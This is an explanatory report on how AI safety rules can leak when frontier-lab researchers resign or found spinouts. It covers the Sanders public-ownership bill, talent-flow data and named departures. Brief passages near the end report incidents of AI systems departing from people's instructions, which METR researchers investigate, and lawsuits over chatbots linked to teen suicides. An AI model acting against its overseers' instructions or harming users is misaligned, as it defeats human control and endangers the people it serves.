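# When AI researchers change employers: how staff moves and new labs carry capabilities past one owner's safety rules

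## What does it mean for AI safety rules to leak through departing staff?

Safety rules for artificial intelligence mostly apply to companies. A law may require a company to test its models before release, a founding charter may commit it to caution, or a large shareholder may vote to hold a project back. But the researchers who do the work can usually resign. If they continue it at a company the rule does not cover, the rule has lowered the risk in one place and raised it in another. Climate economists call this effect leakage. When a country taxes carbon, some production moves abroad, and the rise in emissions there offsets part of the cut at home. Staff are an obvious channel for leakage between frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of what their researchers know is know-how, practical knowledge that people often never write down.

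Suppose a public fund owns half the shares of several large AI developers. One of them, Alder, has a project in which AI models design and run their own training experiments with little human review. The fund's representatives on the board think this is too dangerous for now and secure a twelve-month delay. Eight of the project's researchers disagree, resign and raise private money. Four months later they are doing the same work at a new company, Birch, where the fund has no shares and no board seat. Alder has obeyed the rule, but the delay has shrunk to four months, or somewhat more because Birch starts without Alder's code, computers or trained models.

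Alder is a constrained developer, meaning that an owner, a law or its own charter can enforce a safety rule on it. Birch is unconstrained because that rule does not apply to it, though it may follow other rules and may even be the more careful of the two. The same lab can be constrained under one rule and unconstrained under another, so the labels make sense only when the rule is specified. In June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, Anthropic had two of its models disabled worldwide for most of the month under the first US export controls ever applied to an AI model, so it was constrained under those controls. OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model that month at the government's request. According to Lichtenberg's (2026) *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, an executive order of 2 June asked companies to submit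 advanced models for a 30-day government review but did not require them to, so it constrained nobody in this sense.

### Where an ownership boundary would run

Alder and Birch are invented, but the fund closely resembles one proposed in a bill before the US Senate. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would make the government a public owner, meaning a government or public fund that holds shares in AI developers and can vote on how they act. Each large AI company would pay a tax in newly issued stock, leaving the Treasury with 50 percent of its outstanding shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, halving every existing holder's percentage, as the American Action Forum explained in *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill.

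Under the U.S. Senate text, the levy applies to every class of share in exact proportion, voting or not. It also applies to any stock the company issues later, including stock it gives employees as pay, so that the public's stake stays at half. Short accounts tend to get these two details wrong. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, calls the levy a one-time tax, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a claim on voting shares.

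A seven-member commission would cast the fund's votes and put as many directors on each board as the shares allow. Those directors would have to advance a list of goals that includes public safety, even at the expense of the other shareholders. Sanders said in the release that the public "must have the ability to slow it down".

It is less certain that half the shares would be enough for that. Fifty percent of the votes can block a shareholder resolution but cannot pass one, and a company's managers and board decide its research plans. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah, a tax scholar at the University of Michigan, thought the governance rights in the academic proposal on which the bill draws were too limited. Avi-Yonah would add a "golden share", which carries control rights regardless of how much ordinary stock its holder owns. The bill also forbids the commission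 to use its votes in ways that coordinate the competitive conduct of rival companies, and halting the same research at every lab at once might well count as that. If it did, the commission could delay Alder's project while a competitor, also half public, went ahead with its own. The delay would not constrain that competitor, so Alder's researchers could continue the work there without having to found a company.

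Still, starting a new company is the cleanest way to escape a rule that works through share ownership, because a new company has issued no shares to the public. Such a rule needs a further provision to bring newcomers in. The Sanders bill does this with a sales threshold. It covers a company once its annual gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million, counting AI data centres, computing infrastructure, advanced robotics and what the bill calls AI services. The last category includes only models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a figure that the Treasury would adjust every year as training methods improve. A company that crosses the sales threshold has 90 days to separate its AI business from its other business and pay the tax.

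Birch could stay below the threshold for a long time. If it opened in 2027, sold nothing before 2029 and passed $200 million in sales in 2030, it would have had about three years of research with no public votes on its board. A company funded by investors that never sold anything would never reach the threshold, however dangerous its work. The threshold measures sales, which are a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford a tax but a poor guide to whether it is running a risky experiment.

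The bill blocks some workarounds. Alder could not avoid the rules by moving the project into a subsidiary, because the bill adds together the receipts of companies under common control. It also could not avoid them by selling itself to a foreign shell company if the shareholders stayed largely the same, or if the merged group still had its management and significant business in the United States, because US tax law would then treat the buyer as American. The bill makes an exception for groups with substantial business in the buyer's home country. But the foreign-buyer provision applies to a foreign company that acquires substantially all of a covered company's assets, so it would not cover eight people who resign and set up in London or Toronto without acquiring any of those assets.

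The American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act had not become law by December 2026. The legislative tracker BillTrack50's page *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists one sponsor and no action since the bill was referred to the Finance Committee on the day it was introduced. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. If it does not become law before the 119th Congress ends in January 2027, a sponsor will have to introduce it again.

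OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed a much smaller public stake. Every leading US lab would give 5 percent of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. Tom's Hardware valued OpenAI's 5 percent at about $42.6 billion and noted that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part. The talks were at a very early stage in July 2026, and a deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026).

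A negotiated deal would cover only the companies that signed it. A new company would stay outside until it chose to sign, however large its sales. But a five percent stake would probably not create any safety rule for staff to escape, because leakage is a problem only for owners who can block a company's decisions. A shareholder with five percent of the votes can block very little, and the stake might carry no votes at all. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, which defends a compulsory share tax, predicts that a negotiated deal would more likely produce non-voting stakes or a share of revenue.

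### The ways out

Birch is a spinout, a new company whose founders have just left an existing developer. The eight researchers had other options, and a public owner's control would be different under each option.

One of them might have taken a job at another lab. If the fund owned half of that lab too, and had delayed the same research there, the move would transfer know-how between two constrained developers, but nobody would be free to continue the research. If all eight had joined one new employer together, that would be a team move. A team brings more than eight separate recruits would, because its members already know who does what and together remember most of what the project tried.

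In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the start-up. The licence gives the large company the right to use the start-up's code and models, which staff who resign cannot lawfully bring with them. A public fund that owned half the start-up would keep its shares, and the start-up would have the licence fee, but the people whose work the fund wanted to supervise would now work for the large company. Unlike a resignation, such a deal needs the start-up's consent, so the fund's directors would at least have a chance to oppose it.

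Researchers also return to former employers. A researcher who leaves Alder for Birch and returns after a year comes under the rule again, but Birch's staff keep what they learned from that researcher. Someone could also come to Alder from an unconstrained developer, spend a year on the project, and then return to their old job, taking the project's lessons out of the fund's reach without founding a lab or joining a new employer.

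### What counts as leakage

It would be easy to count everyone who left Alder for an unconstrained developer and call the total leakage. That would be a mistake, because researchers changed jobs before there was any rule. Leakage is an increase in risky activity outside a rule's reach that the rule itself causes. To express it as a rate, divide that increase by the fall in risky activity that the rule brings about inside its reach:

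leakage rate = (rise outside caused by the rule) ÷ (fall inside caused by the rule)

A leakage rate of zero means the rule keeps its full effect. At 100 percent, the risky work has only moved elsewhere, and above that, the rule has made matters worse.

The same reasoning separates induced departures, which would not have happened without the rule, from background turnover, which is people who would have left anyway for pay, interest or other reasons. In a hypothetical group of constrained developers with 1,000 researchers in total, 100 leave in a normal year and 130 leave with the rule in force. In either case, 60 percent of those who leave join unconstrained developers.

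| Researchers per year | Without the rule | With the rule | Caused by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 100 | 130 | 30 |
| Join unconstrained developers | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Go elsewhere | 40 | 52 | 12 |

Of the 78 who join unconstrained developers, 60 would have done so without the rule (background turnover) and 18 do so because of it (leakage). The 60 may each know as much as the 18, so someone worried about the spread of dangerous know-how in general has reason to worry about all 78. But attributing all 78 moves to the rule would overstate leakage more than fourfold.

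The leakage rate measures risky work, not people, so it depends on how much of that work the 18 movers bring about. If 200 of the 1,000 researchers had been on the delayed line of research, the rule stopped all of it for the year, and the 18 all resume it full time and get as much done as before, the leakage rate is 18 ÷ 200, or 9 percent. If each of them also draws in two new colleagues who would otherwise have done something harmless, it is 54 ÷ 200, or 27 percent. To cancel the rule's effect entirely, each mover would have to account for about eleven researchers' worth of risky work at the new employer. That seems like a lot for an average engineer, but it may not be for the one person who knows why the first three attempts failed.

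The table is based on the assumption that the rule affects how many people leave but not where they go, though it could easily affect both. If only half of leavers would have joined unconstrained developers without the rule, the baseline is 50 moves instead of 60, and leakage rises from 18 to 28. The extra ten are people who would have left anyway but joined unconstrained developers because of the rule. The rule can also redirect recruits. A graduate who turns down Alder because of the delay and joins Birch adds to the risky work outside without being counted among Alder's departures.

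People's motives also don't determine which group they belong to. Under the Sanders bill, an Alder employee with stock would see their percentage of the company halve, and Alder would owe the fund one new share for every share it later gave to staff. Birch, below the threshold, would owe nothing. Someone who moved to Birch purely for the money might never have thought about the safety delay, but would not have moved without the public stake. That is an induced departure, caused by the levy rather than the delay. A public owner that wanted to reduce such departures would have to consider how it acquired its shares as well as what it did with them.

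## Who has left the frontier labs since 2020, and where did they go?

No public owner has yet held back research at a frontier lab. The job moves of the past six years therefore show how many people leave without such a rule and where they go, which is the baseline any estimate of leakage needs.

### Hires and departures

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a recent count by Zeki Data, a British data company. Zeki used public information from August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs, such as research scientists and machine-learning engineers, at 10 companies. It left out managers, executives, interns and non-technical employees. The true totals are probably higher, because some people leave few public traces.

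In the second quarter of 2023, Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, hired about 12 people for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, that had fallen to about 2. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for every one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

A lab's ratio of hires to departures can fall because it hires fewer people, even if no more people leave, so DeepMind's figures don't necessarily show a sixfold rise in resignations. A lab that loses 50 researchers a year has a ratio of 12 if it hires 600 and 2 if it hires 100.

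Zeki's growth figures allow a rough estimate of how many people leave. OpenAI's research and engineering staff grew by about 97 percent a year. To grow from 100 people to 197 while hiring 5.7 people for each one who left, a lab would have to hire about 118 and lose about 21. The same calculation for Anthropic, which grew by 152 percent a year, gives about 7 losses for every 100 people employed at the start of the year. Both figures are rough because the growth rates seem to be averages over several years, while the hiring ratios are for 2025 alone. But the loss rate for the hypothetical developers in the previous section, 100 of their 1,000 researchers in a normal year, falls between the two.

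Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Sanders's fund would probably own half of each of these companies and half of Google's parent, Alphabet. At least 60 percent of the leavers would then have moved between companies half owned by the fund. Microsoft has also recruited from DeepMind, so fewer than 40 percent would have reached a company outside the fund, compared with the 60 percent assumed in the hypothetical example. A rule that bound only Google would not have applied to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, so most of DeepMind's leavers would have escaped it.

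Zeki also found that specialists in large language models and in multimodal systems, which handle images or sound as well as text, made up 19.2 percent of DeepMind's leavers and 15.6 percent of its recruits. DeepMind hired two people for every one who left, so 100 leavers would include about 19 of these specialists and the 200 people hired in the same period would include about 31. The number of specialists therefore rose, and Nolan's term "net loss" is accurate only for their share of the staff.

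In 2025 the venture capital firm SignalFire estimated that engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than the reverse, and that the ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These ratios partly reflect Anthropic's youth, because a young company has fewer employees who could leave. SignalFire also found that DeepMind, despite losing far more engineers to Anthropic than it gained, had kept 78 percent of the people it hired over the previous two years, close to Anthropic's 80 percent and well above OpenAI's 67 percent.

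### The wider market for AI workers

Frontier labs employ only a small part of the people who work on AI. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, studied the wider market from 2010 to 2022. They searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records for 213 AI-related terms. They counted one move each time someone left an AI job for a different company. They did this separately for the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia, and kept only moves between publicly listed companies headquartered in the same region.

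Recruitment became more concentrated. Among companies that hired at least one of these workers, the top tenth hired 55.8 percent of them in 2010 and 73.0 percent in 2022. For workers leaving other kinds of job, the top tenth's share stayed near 83 percent, so AI recruitment was becoming more like the rest of the labour market.

The companies at the centre changed more often, though. Li and colleagues scored companies higher if they recruited from other high-scoring companies, and treated the top tenth as the core. In the United States, an average of 72.6 percent of the AI core was still there a year later, compared with 90.5 percent for other jobs. In Southeast Asia, the AI figure was 32.0 percent. Some of this turnover may be noise, because far fewer people leave AI jobs than other jobs, and a handful of hires can lift a small company into the core. Even so, a law that named one year's central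 AI employers would probably need frequent revision.

These results are a poor guide to frontier labs. The study covers AI workers broadly, so a data scientist who left Walmart for General Motors counts as much as a researcher who left Google for Meta. It does not cover the current market, because records of job moves become less complete after 2022. It also leaves out private companies, so a researcher who left Google for OpenAI, Anthropic or a new start-up would not appear in it.

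### Google DeepMind's losses in 2026

Two of DeepMind's best-known researchers left for other frontier labs in June 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models, announced that he was joining OpenAI. John Jumper announced two days later that he was joining Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic. By Zeki's count, 13 of the 29 people named as authors on the AlphaFold2 paper have now left DeepMind.

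Shazeer had left Google before, in October 2021, to found Character.AI. He had co-written the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. In August 2024, Google paid more than $2 billion for a licence-and-hire deal that brought him back with part of the Character.AI team, and he stayed for about 22 months.

In August, Jeff Dean, DeepMind's chief scientist, and three senior colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, left Google to found a company called Discovery Loop. Dean had been at Google for 27 years. The same day, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, handed daily control of the lab to its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, and became DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist.

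A public fund with shares in every large lab would still have had votes at Shazeer's and Jumper's new employers, but not at Discovery Loop.

### The first spinouts

Anthropic is the best-known spinout from a frontier lab. At least eight senior people left OpenAI to start it between December 2020 and February 2021, according to *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026), which traces careers across the industry. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, and Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on its GPT-3 model. OpenAI had drawn many of its own researchers, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and later its chief scientist, from Google Brain, a research group that is now part of DeepMind.

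Several other companies followed over the next four years. In the table, superintelligence means AI that is smarter than any human.

| Company | Founded | Founders came from | Aim or main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Winter 2020–21 | OpenAI | Frontier models, with research on making them safe |
| Character.AI | Late 2021 | Google | Chatbots that play characters |
| xAI | March 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | General-purpose models |
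| Mistral AI | May 2023 | Google DeepMind, Meta | Efficient models, many of them open for others to use |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | OpenAI | Safe superintelligence before any commercial product |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Google DeepMind | Superintelligence |
| Thinking Machines Lab | From October 2024 | OpenAI | General-purpose models that users can adapt |

Some founders took many colleagues with them. When Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, she had a team of about 60 people, 20 of them from OpenAI. Several of the lab's founders had led the final stages of training for OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

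Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a company that a sales threshold would miss. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, reported that it planned to build a superintelligence before selling anything and had raised $3 billion by January 2026.

### The newer spinouts

More recent founders have raised very large sums within months of starting. The asterisks mark companies that aim to automate AI research, the kind of work the invented company Alder had to delay.

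| Company | Founded or first reported | Founders came from | First large funding | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic Labs | 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | $300 million | Automating scientific research |
| Ineffable Intelligence | November 2025 | Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Superintelligence that learns from its own experience |
| Mirendil* | June 2026 | Anthropic, xAI | $200 million | Automating AI research |
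| Discovery Loop* | August 2026 | Google DeepMind | $1.2 billion | Automating research in machine learning, science and engineering |
| Emulate | September 2026 | Google DeepMind | Up to $700 million (in talks) | World models, which simulate environments |
| Warp Sciences | October 2026 | OpenAI | $215 million | An automated laboratory for drug chemistry |

Discovery Loop had 43 staff by December 2026. Dean (2026) wrote in *Our Seed Round* that by then it had run more than 5,000 automated "improvement loops", in which AI agents try to improve the company's models and infrastructure. Stanciuc (2026) described its goal as AI that runs experiments in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. The company was sharing early results with a small group of companies, so its sales were probably far below the Sanders bill's threshold.

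Alphabet was one of Discovery Loop's investors, so a public fund that owned half of Alphabet would have an indirect interest in Discovery Loop. But Alphabet's managers would normally decide how to use whatever rights came with the investment. The fund's connection to the research would be much less direct than when Dean worked at Google.

Two of Mirendil's founders, Behnam Neyshabur and Harsh Mehta, moved from Google to Anthropic in late 2024 and left in December 2025, according to The Next Web (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Mirendil raises $200M to speed up scientific research with AI* (2026) reported that Mehta had helped start Anthropic's efforts to automate parts of its own research. *Investing in Mirendil*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), credits him with building the first version of Anthropic's platform for automated research, at first working alone. Andreessen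 Horowitz is Mirendil's lead investor and has reason to present a founder favorably, but both accounts say that Mehta worked on automating research at Anthropic.

Most of the other new companies automate different kinds of research or are trying to build different kinds of AI. Periodic Labs brought together Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who had led materials and chemistry research at Google Brain and DeepMind. Jeff Dean backed it, according to *Former OpenAI and DeepMind researchers raise whopping $300M seed to automate science*. Warp Sciences, led by OpenAI's former head of science, Kevin Weil, plans to do chemistry in the United States that drug companies now send to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI science head Kevin Weil launches Warp Sciences with $215M*). Emulate, whose founders had worked on DeepMind's Genie models, was negotiating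 with investors, according to *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* (Dina, 2026). Yann LeCun, long sceptical of simply making language models larger, left Meta in January 2026 to found AMI Labs, which is looking for a different route to advanced AI.

A rule against automated AI research might not affect most of these companies, but a rule against building superintelligence would greatly affect Ineffable Intelligence. Its founder, David Silver, led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, a method that trains AI by trial and error. The company was first legally established in November 2025 and was still adding founders in September 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, counted six, including Wojciech Czarnecki. Less than two weeks earlier, Nolan had listed Czarnecki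 as chief technology officer of another company, Fundamental, which he had joined after DeepMind.

Founders don't need a product to attract this money. In July 2026 the OpenAI researcher Miles Wang was negotiating to raise $200 million at a $2 billion valuation for a drug-discovery company that did not yet have a name, according to *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* (Dina, 2026). Reports like this cover people who found investors, or nearly did. Nobody has published a count of researchers who tried to leave a frontier lab to start a company but couldn't raise the money, so the table probably makes starting a lab look easier than it is.

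### Returns

Many founders soon return to the labs they left. Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz all returned from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI in January 2026, about 15 months after the company began to form. Zoph left OpenAI again in June. In July Lilian Weng became the fourth Thinking Machines co-founder to leave within a year, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* cited a report that she was rejoining OpenAI too. She would work there on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop their successors.

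Kyle Kosic had already done the same, leaving OpenAI to co-found xAI in May 2023 and returning a year later. Other founders joined another company instead of returning to their former employer. Safe Superintelligence's chief executive left for Meta in 2025. Ashish Vaswani, who also co-wrote the Transformer paper, left Google in 2021, co-founded two companies, and joined Nvidia in June 2026 when it hired the team behind the second, Essential AI.

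When researchers return to a lab, its rules cover their work again, but they may return too late for this to help. If Alder's researchers had gone back after 15 months, its twelve-month delay would already have ended.

### Moves that the counts miss

Press reports and Zeki's data cover different people. Reporters write mainly about founders, executives and prizewinners. Zeki excludes executives and managers, so its figures would not include Murati's departure from OpenAI. It includes ordinary researchers and engineers, but only in the totals. Axios noted that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. That is more than the combined staff of Discovery Loop and the early Thinking Machines Lab, but the press has probably reported only a few of their moves individually.

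Public profiles can also be out of date. Kahn noticed that in late January 2026, after DeepMind had confirmed Silver's departure, Silver's web page still said he led its reinforcement learning team. An analyst relying on that page would have missed one of the year's best-known departures.

A more serious problem is that job titles rarely show which projects people worked on. Two research engineers might leave DeepMind, one after a year of automating AI experiments and the other after a year of improving speech recognition. Zeki would count them equally, although a rule about automated research would concern only the first. No published dataset shows how many people at a lab were automating research or how much of that work they resumed elsewhere, so nobody can calculate a leakage rate from these counts.

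The counts also don't measure what people took with them, because a change of employer on a professional profile doesn't show it. Axios pointed out that the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit others.

A count of moves also doesn't show whether people left because of a safety rule or for other reasons. When Weng left Thinking Machines Lab, she said that being a co-founder was affecting her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Five current or former DeepMind employees gave Nolan various reasons for departures from the lab, including rivals' pay, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race.

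## Do researchers leave because of safety rules?

Judging by what researchers have said about why they left, only one well-known departure since 2020 clearly began with a company being too cautious. More people have publicly left because a lab was not cautious enough, and most of the others had reasons unrelated to safety. Researchers often explain their departures in farewell posts, interviews or essays, but these explanations are imperfect evidence. A founder raising money has reason to describe a former employer as slow, and someone who still holds the employer's shares has reason to say nothing. Such explanations are still better evidence than the guesses colleagues and reporters make when a leaver stays silent.

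### The chatbot Google would not release

The departure over too much caution led to Character.AI. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at Google's YouTube, started building a chatbot as a side project around 2018. Adiwardana and Luong (2020) introduced it publicly as Meena in *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*. It scored 79 percent on a measure of how sensible and specific its replies were, compared with 86 percent for people. Google did not let outsiders try it. Adiwardana and Luong attributed this to the difficulty of "tackling safety and bias" but said Google might share the trained model with researchers within months.

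Noam Shazeer then joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. The fullest account of what happened next is in Fox Business' March 2023 report, *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. De Freitas and Shazeer asked Google to open the chatbot to outside researchers and to build it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users. Later they asked Google to offer a public demo. Google tested LaMDA in Assistant but did not offer the demo. When the two men prepared to leave, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA but would not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character.AI that November.

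The researchers told colleagues they were frustrated that Google would not give them permission to launch. They were otherwise free to continue their research at Google, where they had computers and a chief executive who wanted to keep them.

### Safety or reputation?

Safety was one of the reasons Google gave for not releasing the chatbot. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on it until 2020, said that Google's leadership rejected even a limited release because the chatbot did not meet the company's 2018 AI principles on safety and fairness. Some employees also remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users deliberately prompted it to produce statements supporting Hitler.

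Shazeer gave a different reason. In *Universally Accessible Intelligence* (Shazeer and Wang, 2023), an interview published by Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in Character.AI, he said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Current and former employees quoted by Fox Business also said executives worried about Google's reputation and its search advertising, which brought in most of the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet.

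Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, supports Shazeer's explanation. About two months later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on LaMDA, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect. Another account of the period, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, describes lower standards for release. ChatGPT's success gave Google more to lose by holding its chatbot back, without making the chatbot any less likely to mislead or insult people.

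Google could reply that it had made the model safer and more accurate in the meantime, and that withholding a chatbot protects fewer people once a rival offers a similar one. Safety and reputation are also hard to separate as motives, because a chatbot that praised Hitler would embarrass Google by doing something harmful. Safety was probably a real reason for the refusal, but reputation and competition seem to have determined how long it lasted.

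A researcher who cannot launch a product may be just as frustrated whether managers fear harm or bad headlines. But the managers' motive affects how long the frustration lasts. Google relented when a competitor launched. A public owner that cared only about safety might still refuse, and more of its researchers might leave while they waited.

### What happened at Character.AI

Shazeer chose a product he could launch quickly. He told Wang that an AI doctor would have to be very careful about false information, but "friends you can do really fast". The company released its chatbots in 2022. According to Wang, by September 2023 it had millions of daily users who spent an average of two hours a day on it. Investors had valued it at more than $1 billion in March 2023, when it had no revenue, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares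 Bankruptcy*.

In August 2024, Google rehired both founders and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal. The licence was non-exclusive, so Character.AI could license the same technology to others, and Google also hired the start-up's research team, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. Shazeer worked on Gemini, and De Freitas became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. By then Google had its own public chatbot, so the refusal that had driven them out no longer applied. Because the deal was so large, it is impossible to know how much that mattered to them.

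Two months later, Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued Character.AI, Google and the two founders. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after long, intimate conversations with one of the company's chatbots. Families in several other states also sued over deaths or psychological harm. One of Garcia's lawyers said the chatbot that Google had refused to release was the "precursor" of Character.AI, according to Fortune (2025), while Google said it had not been involved in developing Character.AI's products.

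In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed the Garcia case to proceed and rejected Google's request to rule that it could not be liable for aiding Character.AI's alleged misconduct (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit*). She noted in her order that Google had given the start-up access to its cloud computing infrastructure, and she dismissed only one claim, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In January 2026 the two companies agreed in principle to settle several of the families' lawsuits. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the court filings. No court has therefore decided whether the chatbots caused the deaths.

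The lawsuits forced Character.AI to become somewhat more cautious, but only about three years after its launch, when both founders had already returned to Google. In October 2025 the company announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats. A year later it filed for bankruptcy. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) cited "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and warned that the platform would close if it found no suitable buyer.

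Character.AI probably undid only a small part of the benefit of Google's refusal, if the benefit is measured by the number of people exposed to the chatbot, because its millions of users were far fewer than Google Assistant's 500 million. The answer could be quite different if the measure is harm. Character.AI's users included teenagers who formed close attachments to invented characters, which a chatbot inside Google Assistant might never have encouraged.

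Shazeer's second departure from Google, in June 2026, looks much more like background turnover, since there is no evidence that a safety rule played a part. His announcement called leaving "a difficult decision" and praised his colleagues at Google, but gave no reason for the move (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). At OpenAI he would research methods for building models (Chang, 2026, *Google loses Gemini co-lead as engineering VP joins OpenAI*). Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* pointed to reports of concern inside Google about its AI coding products, but that explanation did not come from Shazeer.

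### Why similar cases are hard to find

No other well-documented departure since 2020 fits this pattern as clearly. Some newer spinouts do work that a strict safety rule might forbid, but their founders could often have done it at their previous employers. Harsh Mehta, for example, was already automating research at Anthropic before he co-founded Mirendil.

More researchers may have left because of safety rules than the public record suggests. People who resign because a lab is careless want others to know, but those who resign because a safety review blocked their project have little to gain from saying so, especially when they are looking for investors or a new job. They can say instead that they wanted to move faster. Shazeer told Wang that he wanted to "maximally accelerate", but readers would have learned little from that phrase if other people had not described Google's refusals. Less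 prominent researchers rarely explain their departures in public.

### Leaving because the rules are too weak

Some people who thought their lab was too careless joined or founded one they expected to be more careful, and others stopped working for frontier labs.

| Who left | Left | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders | OpenAI, 2020–21 | Founded a new frontier lab |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic |
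| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic in September 2026 | Joined Anthropic, then left the industry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, September 2026 | Joined METR, an independent research organisation |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, September 2026 | Joined METR |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Published an essay calling for stricter safeguards |

Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that Anthropic grew out of a group at OpenAI who believed that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that making them larger was not enough without work on safety. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that the split was over OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft or its decision to sell access to its models, as outsiders often claimed. He said it was more productive to pursue your own vision than to argue with someone else's. He objected to how OpenAI's leaders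 made decisions, but did not name a specific rule they should have adopted.

Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling AI systems smarter than people, wrote on X when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said his team had struggled to get enough computing power. He joined Anthropic later the same month.

Coxon made the same move but was disappointed. He had spent three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he considered more cautious. When he resigned in September 2026, he wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards AI that could improve itself, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He said that Anthropic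 was "trying its best" but had no plan yet to ensure that AI more capable than people would obey its creators.

Benton had led a safety research team at Anthropic, and Engels had worked on safety at Google DeepMind. Both warned that AI was advancing faster than the safeguards and public oversight meant to control it. *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (International Business Times, 2026) reported that they went to METR to investigate incidents in which AI systems depart from people's instructions or intentions. It also reported that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity to leave, so money would have been a reason for him to stay.

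Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, wrote that the company was failing "to achieve the level of care that I believe is needed" as it hurried from one launch to the next. He wanted AI labs to operate like nuclear power plants, planning slowly and keeping enough layers of backup that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and improving its live monitoring of models, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

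None of these departures is leakage, because no safety rule caused them, but some still spread capabilities. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly out of concern for safety and started another frontier lab. By contrast, Coxon stopped training frontier models for anyone when he left.

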